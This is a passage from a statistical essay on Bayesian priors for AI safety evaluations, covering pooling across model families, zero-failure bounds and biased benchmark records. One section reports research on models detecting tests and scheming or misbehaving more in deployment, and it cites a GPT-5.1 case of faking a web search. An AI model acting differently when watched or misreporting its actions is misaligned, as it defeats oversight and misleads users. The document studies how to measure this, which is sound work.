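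The log odds for the two models typically differ by about 0.7, according to a rough calculation that allows for sampling error. The difference between two exchangeable effects has variance 2τ², so τ is about 0.5. Some of that variation may not come from the models. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between neighbouring models, though changes to the system prompt also affected the weekly figures.

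Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, cover many more models. They gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated robot that looks after patients, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Violation rates ranged from 6% to 98%. Converting their results and the others to log odds gives approximate values of τ:

| Models compared | Source | Approximate τ |
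|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, misbehaviour in real use | Williams and colleagues | 0.5 |
| Four Gemma generations, harmful requests | Mitra | 0.4 |
| Gemini models, robot instructions | Nakao and Takemoto | 0.4 |
| Claude models, robot instructions | Nakao and Takemoto | 0.5 |
| GPT models, robot instructions | Nakao and Takemoto | 0.9 |
| Gemma models, robot instructions | Nakao and Takemoto | 1.1 |

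These estimates lie on both sides of 0.61, so they do not settle whether the model with 12 failures should pass. They are also imprecise, since a τ of 0.4 estimated from four models is compatible with anything from roughly 0.2 to 1.5. But all these estimates are above 0.28, so the model would fail the stricter rule whichever one the lab chose.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, provides the best evidence for borrowing within a model family. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, harmful compliance on a test of hateful content stayed below 0.12%, and the Qwen family was similarly steady. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that one model is reasonably representative of its family, but add that their data cannot establish whether this will hold for future generations. Stability in percentage points can also be misleading near zero, because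 rates of 0.02% and 0.12% differ by only 0.1 percentage points but by 1.8 in log odds.

A model family's record on one test may not carry over to another, either. Llama models were among the most cautious in that audit, but in the robot test they had the highest violation rate of any major family, averaging 81%. A prior for the robot test based on Llama's record with hateful content would have been badly wrong.

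### Correlated errors

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and models from different developers learn from much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Having the same developer raised the rate by 2 percentage points on that leaderboard and by 7 on a second. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

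Other measurements suggest that models from different developers are less diverse than they seem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) mapped the kinds of prompt that produced unsafe behaviour in five models. Pairs of the three Anthropic models shared 48% to 55% of their combined weak spots, and pairs from different developers shared 53% to 69%.

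The evidence on stronger models is mixed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by stronger models failed in more distinct ways than those written by weaker models, contrary to what Kim and colleagues found for multiple-choice questions. But even the least similar pair of models failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance.

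Effects can be correlated and still be exchangeable. In the random-effects model, they are correlated because they share an unknown mean μ. But the model assumes that every pair of effects is equally correlated, which is wrong if AI models from one developer form a cluster.

Shared errors also reduce the amount of evidence. If k results have a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent results. With ρ at 0.77, as in the forecasting study, three models count as 1.2 independent ones, and no number of models would count as more than 1.3. Safety failures may be less correlated, but the same problem arises whenever models fail on the same prompts. Their totals on one set of prompts will be similar, which makes τ look small, but a different set could raise or lower all of them together.

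### Grouping models by developer and family

If some models are more alike than others, the lab can add levels to the model:

θ = μ + developer + family + model

With this form of partial pooling, the estimate for a new model draws most on results from its own family, less on those from the developer's other models, and least on those from other developers' models. *The Sequential Nature of Science* (Mikhaeil, Green and Blei, 2025) proposes a similar structure for research methods. That structure assumes exchangeability only among studies with the same label.

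In the robot test, family averages had a standard deviation of about 1.2 in log odds, while Claude models differed from one another by about 0.5. In the example of 12 failures, a long record within a family like Claude would get 27% of the weight. For a new developer's first model, all the other families together would get about 5% of the weight.

Estimating these terms requires results on the same test from several families, with several models in each. Nakao and Takemoto fitted a model with a family term to 45 open-weight models. Once they had accounted for size and release date, the estimated differences between families fell to zero. This would mean families differ only because some contain newer or larger models. But they had data on just four families, and they call the result suggestive. If it is right, the poor record of small predecessors should not count against a large new model,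 though ignoring that record would discard useful evidence if the result is wrong.

### Adding a trend

A trend replaces the constant average with a line:

θ = a + b × x + model

Here x is the release date or a measure of capability. In Nakao and Takemoto's analysis, newer models and larger models violated the rules less often. But models of the same size and date still differed by about 15 percentage points, or roughly 0.7 in log odds, which is too much unexplained variation to settle the example. The pace of improvement also differed between developers, with steady gains for Claude and GPT models but not for Gemini or Qwen models.

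Capability scores show similar leftover variation. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models' scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test. After they accounted for computing power, release period and developer, the most efficient tenth of major developers' models still used computing power at least 41 times as effectively as the least efficient tenth. That converts roughly to a standard deviation of 0.5 in log odds.

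A new model also lies beyond the range of the data by definition, since its date is later than all the others and it may be more capable as well. For a straight line fitted to k models with precisely measured rates, the variance of the prediction is

τ² × [1 + 1/k + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²],

where x̄ is the average date of the earlier models. The last term grows as the new model moves further from that average. With four evenly spaced releases, the standard deviation for the fifth is 1.6τ. If τ is 0.5 and the line happens to predict −3.0, the estimate for the model with 12 failures becomes 10.7%, and it fails. With ten releases the multiplier falls to 1.2.

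The formula assumes that the line continues, and past releases give conflicting evidence on whether it does. Williams and colleagues report rates for GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. In a rough calculation on eight kinds of disallowed content, the average of the first three models was typically off from GPT-5.4's rate by a factor of 1.7, and GPT-5.2's rate alone was off by a factor of 1.5. A line through the first three was off by a factor of only 1.3 or 1.4, depending on whether it used release order or dates. For Gemma, however, the line was less accurate than the average. A line through the first three generations predicts a failure rate of 14% for the fourth and their average predicts 6.8%, while the observed rate was 4.6%.

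A trend fitted to older models' known failures would not include a kind of failure that first appears in a new model. With GPT-5.1, for example, OpenAI found a new form of deception in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had performed a search.

### Letting old results fade

A drift term treats each model as a departure from the last one:

θ_new = θ_last + drift

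The drift has mean zero and a variance that grows with the time between releases. If a typical change of 0.7 over the three months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is representative, the variance grows by about 0.17 a month. Suppose the lab's last model, rather than its long-run average, had log odds of exactly −3.0. The estimate for the new model would be 10.4% if it were released three months later and 11.5% if it were released a year later.

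Estimating the drift requires dated results from many successive releases on an unchanged test. The drift term also poorly describes an abrupt change in behaviour caused by a new training method. A robust mixture prior can give the earlier results less weight after such a change, but only if the new result conflicts with them clearly enough.

### When models behave differently in tests

So far the example has assumed that the test measures what the lab cares about, which is usually how often the model will fail in use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap between test and use as the failure rate in test-like conditions minus the rate in deployment-like ones. This definition requires only that features of a test change the model's behaviour, whether or not the model is aware of anything.

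In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and a safety claim allows a rate of up to 10% in deployment. If the gap (the test rate minus the deployment rate) is −20 percentage points, the deployment rate is 25% and the claim is false. They also prove that an average over both kinds of context cannot reveal the gap. With equal numbers of test-like and deployment-like cases, a model that shows a behaviour in every test and never in deployment averages 50%, and so does a model that shows it half the time in both.

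There is strong evidence that models can tell tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of standard evaluation transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which frontier models told the two apart at rates well above chance, especially in agent tasks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that separated test prompts from real ones in all six open-weight models it examined.

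It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar result from Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though only in some cases. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study that found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models, and another in which models' stated awareness of a test had little effect on their behaviour.

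A developer cannot rule out a gap by searching for statements about being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that in most of its safety evaluations the Beam model mentioned being tested about as often as in ordinary use, but cautions that a model's silence is not evidence that it failed to detect a test.

### Why pooling cannot remove a shared bias

Suppose that every model's log odds of failure are lower in tests than in use by the same amount. Each result is then

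yᵢ = θᵢ + β + chance error,

where β is the shared bias. The results determine only the sum μ + β. An average of −3.0 fits a true μ of −3.0 with no bias exactly as well as a true μ of −2.0 with a bias of −1.0. Adding models makes the estimate of the sum more precise, which narrows the interval around what may be the wrong number. As Mikhaeil and colleagues point out, the random-effects model deals with this by assuming that the biases average zero, and no amount of data from the same kind of study can check that assumption.

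Zou and Ding (2026), in *Bias-aware meta-analysis*, suggest reporting how large a bias would overturn the conclusion. Their approximation implies that, with many studies, this bias is about the distance between the pooled estimate and the limit, and adding studies hardly increases it. In the example, the earlier models average −3.0 in log odds and the 10% limit is −2.2, a gap of 0.8. The average earlier model would therefore be at the limit if the odds of failure were 2.2 times as high in use as in tests, whether the lab had tested ten models or a thousand. The shift from 5% to 25% in Vishwarupe and colleagues' example is more than twice that gap.

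If the bias is the same for old and new models, it cancels when the lab compares them, so the test can still show that a new model is worse than its predecessors. But the bias may not be constant. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites evidence that larger models are better at recognizing when they are being tested, so part of an apparent improvement over time could come from an increase in the bias.

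An analyst can add a bias term to the model. *A robust Bayesian bias-adjusted random effects model for consideration of uncertainty* (2022) does this with a range of priors for the bias instead of a single one. This represents the uncertainty more accurately, but reducing it requires measurements under conditions similar to real use.

Williams and colleagues obtained such measurements by taking real conversations with an earlier model and having the new model write the next reply, so the method reuses the earlier model's conversations but not its failure rates. The replies looked like tests about as rarely as real traffic did. In 13 comparable cases where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in seven, which is little better than guessing. However,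 the simulation underestimated the rate of calculator deception in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21, and a sample of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

### What should a lab borrow?

A lab could borrow both the mean and the spread of its earlier results, only the spread, or nothing. The choice affects how often it passes a model that is above the limit (false reassurance) or holds back one that is below it (a false alarm). The table applies the 10% rule to 100 tests of two hypothetical models, with true failure rates of 15% and 6%.

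| Policy | Failures needed to hold the model back | Chance of passing the 15% model | Chance of holding back the 6% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow mean and spread, τ = 0.2 | 25 | 99% | Almost 0% |
| Borrow mean and spread, τ = 0.5 | 13 | 25% | 0.7% |
| Borrow mean and spread, τ = 1.0 | 11 | 10% | 4% |
| Borrow only the spread | 11 | 10% | 4% |
| Borrow nothing | 11 | 10% | 4% |

With τ at 0.2, the lab would release almost every model that fails 15% of the time, so testing would hardly matter. With τ at 0.5, the choice of whether to borrow is closer. If 5% of new models had the higher failure rate and the rest had the lower one, borrowing would prevent about 29 false alarms per 1,000 models and cause about seven more false reassurances. That is worthwhile if a false reassurance is less than about four times as bad as a false alarm. If 20% of new models had the higher rate, borrowing would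 cause more mistakes than it prevented.

Borrowing the mean is most defensible for a small update to an existing model, when the test is expensive and the possible harm is limited. Borrowing can also make a lab more cautious. Developers often test many versions of a model and release one that scored well, so its score tends to overstate its performance (the winner's curse). If earlier models averaged a 20% failure rate and the chosen version fails 5 of 100 tests, borrowing with a τ of 0.5 raises its estimated failure rate from 5% to 9.7%.

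If a lab uses no results from earlier models, it does not have to argue about which models are relevant, and a developer cannot improve a result by choosing a flattering comparison. This is the better policy after a major change in training or safeguards, when even the spread of earlier results may be a poor guide. However, the lab gives up all the protection that earlier results offer against lucky or unlucky results in small tests.

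If the lab borrows only the spread from earlier models and puts a flat prior on μ, the new model's estimate stays at 12%. The spread helps the lab judge how far that result applies. With a τ of 0.5, the predicted failure rate for a comparable successor runs from 3% to 38%, which is a strong reason to test the successor instead of extending the old approval to it. Borrowing only the spread is the most defensible of the three policies for a decision about severe harm, because past models provide reasonable evidence that failure rates change a lot between releases but much weaker evidence that the next rate will be low.

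A false alarm also tends to be easier to correct than a false reassurance, because the lab can run more tests before release. If the new model then failed 60 of 500 tests, its estimated failure rate would exceed 10% for any τ greater than 0.27, and every spread measured above is larger than that.

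## What does a prior add when a test finds no failures?

Even a larger test may find no failures. In the last example, earlier models averaged −3.0 in log odds with a τ of 0.5. If the new model fails none of 200 tests, its measured log odds are minus infinity, and the shrinkage formula cannot use them. Switching to the plain failure rate does not help, because its usual standard error, √(q(1 − q)/n), is zero when the measured rate q is zero. The resulting interval has no width, as if 200 clean tests had proved that the model never fails.

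Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this is an extreme case of a more general problem. In their simulations of language model tests with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and even less often in smaller tests. They recommend a beta posterior or the Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian alternative that remains valid when a test finds no failures. Their main simulation drew true rates evenly between 0 and 1, which suits a flat prior better than most safety tests would.

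A common fix is to add half a failure and half a success to the data. For 0 failures in 200 tests, this gives log odds of −6.0 with a standard error of 1.4, and the shrinkage formula then estimates the new model's failure rate at 3.4%. A rough calculation with the same prior and the exact probability of 200 clean tests gives 1.9%. The fix makes a fairly informative result look very imprecise, so the formula pulls the estimate too far towards the earlier models.

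### Zero failures in 200 tests

If each test fails independently with probability r, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember when they read of an operation with no complications. For 200 clean tests the upper 95% limit is 1.5%. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

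The Bayesian version starts from a beta prior, whose parameters a and b act like counts of earlier failures and passes. If the model fails x of n tests, the posterior is Beta(a + x, b + n − x), so a test with no failures adds n to b and leaves a unchanged. Each upper limit in this table is the value that r falls below with 95% probability.

| Prior | Mean before the test | Upper 95% limit before the test | Upper 95% limit after 0 failures in 200 |
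|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), which is flat | 50% | 95% | 1.5% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 99% | 0.95% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Beta(0.5, 49.5) | 1% | 3.8% | 0.77% |
| Beta(0.5, 1720) | 0.03% | 0.11% | 0.10% |

The flat prior reproduces the rule of three. Beta(0.5, 49.5), equivalent to 50 earlier tests, roughly halves the limit, but most of the reduction comes from changing a from 1 to 0.5, which lowers the limit from 1.5% to 0.95%. The 49 additional clean tests lower it only to 0.77%. Beta(1, 99) has the same mean and twice the effective sample size, yet it gives a higher limit. When the data contain no failures, the limit depends heavily on a, and few people could justify choosing 0.5 over 1.

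A lab that wants to claim a failure rate below 0.1% needs a much stronger prior. With a at 0.5 and no failures, the upper limit is about 1.92/(b + n). To bring this down to 0.001, b + n must be about 1,920, so with 200 new tests, b must be about 1,720. In this case, shown in the last row of the table, the prior alone puts the limit at 0.11%, and the new test lowers it only to 0.10%. If each earlier model had also passed 200 tests, the lab would need between eight and nine such models, with their results counted at full weight as though they came from the new model. The rule of three, which uses no earlier results, would require about 3,000 tests of the new model without a failure.

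### Vague priors and cautious limits

In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue that no prior is neutral when the count is zero. In their example, doctors inject a new X-ray contrast agent into 167 patients and see no serious reactions. Symmetric priors that statisticians call noninformative put the upper limit on the rate of serious reactions anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on the prior. These priors are also implausible, because they give even odds that more than half of all patients will react.

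They propose basing the prior on what doctors already know. The old agent harmed 0.15% of patients, so they set the prior mean to that rate and give a 95% probability to rates below 0.75%. The beta distribution that fits these two judgements is Beta(0.042, 27.96). It carries only as much weight as data from 28 patients, but it lowers the upper limit after the 167 patients to 0.11%, because its very small first parameter puts most of the probability close to zero. By a rough calculation, the prior gives a probability of over 70% that fewer than one patient in 100,000 will react, which would make the new agent at least 150 times safer than the old one. That probability results from the choice of a beta distribution, since neither judgement implies it.

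Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper limit merely to be cautious, because it can make a real illness look less likely. The newborn daughter of one of them, who did have a rare metabolic disorder, was the first child to test positive for it in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Under the rule of three, the false-positive rate could be up to 0.023%, and using that limit gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using the average rate under their own posterior, one in 14,000, gave a 5.3% chance.

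Similarly, a lab that corrected a safety test's results using the highest plausible false-positive rate for its judge could remove real failures from those results.

### How medicine handles rare events

Medical researchers often have to combine trials in which hardly anyone suffered the side effect in question. Günhan, Röver and Friede (2018), in *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events*, use a binomial-normal model for this. It replaces the normal likelihood for each estimate with binomial counts for each arm of each trial:

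xᵢⱼ ~ Binomial(nᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)

logit(pᵢⱼ) = αᵢ ± θᵢ/2

Here j indexes the arm, treated or control, and the sign is plus for the treated arm. Each trial has its own baseline αᵢ, which the model does not pool, and the log odds ratios θᵢ vary around μ as before. A trial with no events does not need 0.5 added to its cell counts.

If every event in the data falls in one arm, the likelihood alone gives an infinite estimate of μ. To prevent this, Günhan and colleagues give μ a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.82, which puts 95% probability on odds ratios between 1/250 and 250. By the 4/√n rule, this prior carries as much information as two patients. The usual correction also adds two patients, but it adds them to every trial with a zero count, whereas the prior adds them once to the whole analysis. The prior's range is much wider than that of the effects seen in 37,773 Cochrane meta-analyses,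 where 95% of the estimated average odds ratios lay between about 0.14 and 8. For τ, Günhan and colleagues use the half-normal prior with scale 0.5.

They tested the method on simulated sets of two, three and five trials with baseline risks between 0.5% and 5%. Maximum likelihood, the standard non-Bayesian method, underestimated τ and often failed to produce an answer. It was also badly biased when the treatment prevented events, because many treated groups then had none. With the weakly informative prior, bias was smaller and intervals were shorter than with a vague prior or maximum likelihood. Coverage was above 95% except when the treatment cut the odds about 150-fold. An effect that large lies near the edge of what the prior allows, so the analysis pulls the estimate towards zero.

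The method can't estimate much from very few events. Three studies of a drug for children with liver transplants recorded three cases of a lymphatic disease in total, two with the drug and one without. The estimated odds ratio was 2.0, with an interval from 0.2 to 25. The estimate of τ was 0.33, very close to the median of its prior.

Most safety tests have no control arm, so an analyst who copied this model would be left with only the baseline. Günhan and colleagues give the baseline a normal prior on the log odds with a standard deviation of 10. This prior is harmless when comparing two arms, but with 0 failures in 200 it gives an upper limit of about 0.3% by a rough calculation, a fifth of the limit from the flat prior. The limit is lower because a prior this wide in log odds puts much of its probability on rates below one in a million.

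### Taking the worst prior that fits

The contrast agent and wide normal prior examples both show that specifying a complete distribution can add claims that nobody meant to make. Engineers who assess safety-critical software can avoid this with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few properties of the prior that the evidence supports, then finds which of all the priors with those properties gives the least favourable answer.

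Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work this out for self-driving cars. The assessor states a confidence c that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal g, and wants to claim that the rate is below some less demanding limit p. After n clean tests, the confidence in that claim is at least

c(1 − g)ⁿ / [c(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ].

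The worst prior puts probability c exactly at g, the highest rate the stated belief allows, and the rest just above p, where the claim is false but testing is least likely to reveal it.

The formula also works for a test of 200. In this table, the goal is 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10,000.

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Lowest limit that 200 clean tests support | Clean tests needed to claim a rate below 0.1% |
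|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 1.5% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 0.38% | 830 |

An assessor who is undecided about whether the system meets the goal ends up close to the rule of three, and one who doubts it needs more evidence than that rule would require. Even if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the system meets the goal, 200 clean tests raise confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% only to 91.5%. No number of clean tests can support a limit below the goal, because the assessor's stated belief contains no information about lower rates.

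The numbers are much larger for cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, classical statistics requires 275 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues find that 69 million are enough for an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. They suggest basing this prior confidence, c, on how many similar systems, checked in a similar way, met the goal. This is demanding because someone must have followed those systems long enough to know whether they met it.

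The method can also carry evidence over from an earlier version. In the same example, a first version has driven the 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the second version is no worse, the second version needs no further driving. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles, and if 80% sure, about 170 million, which is more than the first version needed. This odd result arises because the assessor has no separate goal for the second version, only the belief that it is probably no worse than the first. The 2025 paper *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* warns that even small changes to software can shift its behaviour enough to make earlier evidence unrepresentative, which is a reason to keep such beliefs modest.

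The same problem arises when the system stays the same but its conditions of use change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car tested in winter and then driven in summer, when dangerous conditions are rarer. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 failure-free summer ones. Each additional winter scenario adds less, because winter driving cannot remove the remaining doubt about summer.

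A prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that the worst prior for a limit on the failure rate is not the worst one for the chance of getting through the next thousand uses without a failure. This answers part of the objection from Winkler and colleagues, since an assessor who works out the worst case for the final decision cannot be misled as the screening programme would have been. It does not answer their other objection, that a worst case discards information.

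Worst-case priors do not protect against a wrong model of the data either. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), by the same two researchers, shows that records which do not distinguish missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor uses them conservatively.

### Sets of priors for language models

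An analyst can also report the range of answers that a set of priors allows, instead of only the worst. For 0 failures in 200, beta priors with a between 0.5 and 1 and b between 1 and 49.5 give upper limits from 0.77% to 1.5%.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* lets an assessor state prior beliefs as ranges, such as that a model succeeds on 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks and that this belief should count as much as 30 to 100 observations. The method converts these ranges into a set of priors and returns upper and lower curves for the posterior. It defines reliability as the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without any failure, which is stricter than a failure rate. With a flat prior and 200 tests passed without a failure, for example, the chance of passing another 1,000 without one is 201/1,201, or 17%.

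The synthetic experiments used four kinds of task and a known overall success rate of 58.6%. With 100 to 1,000 tests of each kind and the correct mix of tasks, the method's central estimates ran from 57.4% to 58.2%. A single flat prior gave 57.8%, so using a set of priors mainly showed how much the choice of prior mattered. With ten times as many tests, two of the three reported ranges of medians lie entirely below the matching 90% intervals. This is impossible if the medians and intervals come from the same posteriors, so at least some of the large-sample figures must be wrong. The experiments also do not show how the method performs when a test finds no failures, because their success rate was only about 59%.

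The experiments on real models show more clearly that a system's success rate depends on how people use it. GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55% on another. If questions like those on the second test make up a tenth of real use, the overall success rate is about 87%, and if they make up nine-tenths, it is about 59%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the mix hardly matters. Engineers call this mix the operational profile. The method takes it as an input, and the experiments simply set it by the sizes of the benchmarks. The method also assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, which excludes agents that carry memory between tasks.

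### When use differs from the test

Finding no failures in 200 tests supports an upper limit of 1.5% on the failure rate, but only for inputs drawn independently from the same mix as the test. If the 200 tests are five attempts at each of 40 tasks, and the model either always or never fails on a given task, they count as only 40 tests and the limit is 7%. If only ten of the 200 inputs were medical questions, the limit for medical questions is 26%. In a hospital where half of all questions are medical, failures on those questions alone could then produce an overall failure rate of 13%. The test gives no limit for kinds of input it left out.

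Even a test with the right mix of prompts can be too small to reveal rare failures. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 98% chance of passing 200 tests, but will fail about 100 times in a million uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of prompts, which lets them forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. A prompt that fails once in 1,000 attempts counts as clean in an ordinary test, but its estimated probability still informs their forecast.

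Attackers choose their inputs rather than drawing them at random, and they can retry. 200 clean tests can't rule out a 1.5% success rate per attempt. At that rate, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts. A prior built from earlier clean tests does not help, because those tests also sampled ordinary requests.

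A lab has to sample attackers instead of prompts to put an upper limit on the share of attackers who could succeed. If 200 independently recruited people, each with the same time and tools, all failed to break a model's safeguards, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.5% on the share of similar people who could succeed. The limit would not cover attackers with more time, and it would stop being useful once a successful attacker published the method.

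## What records would a prior for safety evaluations need?

The priors from Cochrane data use many groups of comparable trials, with an estimate y and a standard error s for each trial. Van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman had 1,635 such groups, averaging about 11 trials each. The grouping matters as much as the number of trials, because researchers estimate τ from differences within groups and the variation in μ from differences between groups. AI developers publish many results, but few of those results form such groups.

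Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in a single release. One result on a benchmark is not enough to estimate τ. Baack and colleagues think developers choose these benchmarks more for marketing than for measurement.

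The supporting material for safety claims is often missing too. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most consequential claims are often the hardest to reproduce, because developers routinely withhold what an outsider would need to check them.

### Two databases of results

Researchers have begun to collect existing evaluation results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format and a public database with about 230,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. The number of results is more than ten times the number of trials behind the Cochrane priors.

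Each record must give the model, the benchmark, the score and the source. Optional fields cover the judge model and its instructions, an agent's tools and limits, and the settings for generating outputs. An optional second file can hold the outcome of every item, with prompts, outputs and tool calls. Records converted from Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, can also list repeated attempts at an item separately. The format can therefore hold nearly everything the corrections in earlier sections require.

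In practice, most of the optional fields are empty. Averaged across the 31 formats in which the results arrived, only 30% of records included a sample size, 23% included the token limit, and 23% included the temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are. An unknown temperature adds unexplained variation, which τ can account for. An unknown sample size is worse because the analyst needs it to calculate s. For a well-known benchmark, the analyst can look up the number of questions, but not how many times the model attempted each one.

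Little of the database is obviously about safety. None of the 25 benchmarks with the most results is a dedicated safety test, although two of them, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, include a safety score. Those 25 supply only a quarter of the results, so the rest may include many safety results.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combine records from this database with descriptions of the benchmarks and models in *Evaluation Cards*. They examined 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They counted a result as minimally reproducible only if it included the temperature and token limit and, for agents, also the scaffold, the test plan and the limits on the agent. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one of the required details. No result for an agent included the test plan or the limits. In 180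 cases where both the developer and an outsider had tested a model on the same benchmark, the outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic details and the developers none.

The most useful records for estimating how much labs differ are those in which several organisations tested the same model on the same benchmark, but these are rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark had only one reporter, leaving about 900 with more than one. In 94 of the 181 groups where they could compare scores on the same metric, the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. Their threshold ignores sampling error, so some of these differences may be chance, but others are far too large to be. GPT-5's reported scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, a difference of 2.8 in log odds. The reporters may have used different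 settings, but a reader cannot tell if they leave the settings out.

Only 0.8% of safety benchmark results come from the developer alone, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks. This low share offers limited reassurance, because a database of public results omits any safety test that a developer ran internally and never published.

### Results that never reach the database

In medicine, registering trials before they start lets others notice when a result is missing. Reuel and colleagues included a field for a link to a registered plan, but it was empty for every benchmark. An analyst who builds a prior from these records therefore has no list of the tests that developers planned and ran but did not report.

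A developer may also test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Earlier research reported that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release, on a platform that ranks models by comparing their answers. Yang and Chen (2026) use this as a reference case in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, where they ask how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before a published lead stops being convincing. The answer depends on how similar the variants' scores are, because testing 27 near-copies gives hardly more chance of a lucky score than testing one model.

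The similarity between related models is easy to overestimate. In one family of models, answers to individual questions had a correlation of 0.90, but overall scores had a correlation of only 0.46. The overall score gave two benchmarks equal weight, and the smaller one, with 1,319 questions, accounted for 91% of the chance variation. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects in the larger benchmark instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92, so the correlation also depends on what population the questions represent. They use 0.42, 0.56 and 0.71 as illustrative correlations because nobody outside a company can measure the correlation among its unpublished model variants.

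A small calculation shows what this selection does to a prior. Suppose a developer tests k variants that are all equally safe and publishes the lowest failure rate. If the chance errors in any two variants' log odds have a correlation of ρ, the published figure is too low on average by

s × √(1 − ρ) × e,

where e is the expected value of the largest of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. The table gives the approximate published failure rate when every variant truly fails 10% of the time and faces 100 tests, so that s is 0.33.

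| Variants tested | ρ = 0.42 | ρ = 0.56 | ρ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 7.6% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| 27 | 6.3% | 6.7% | 7.2% |

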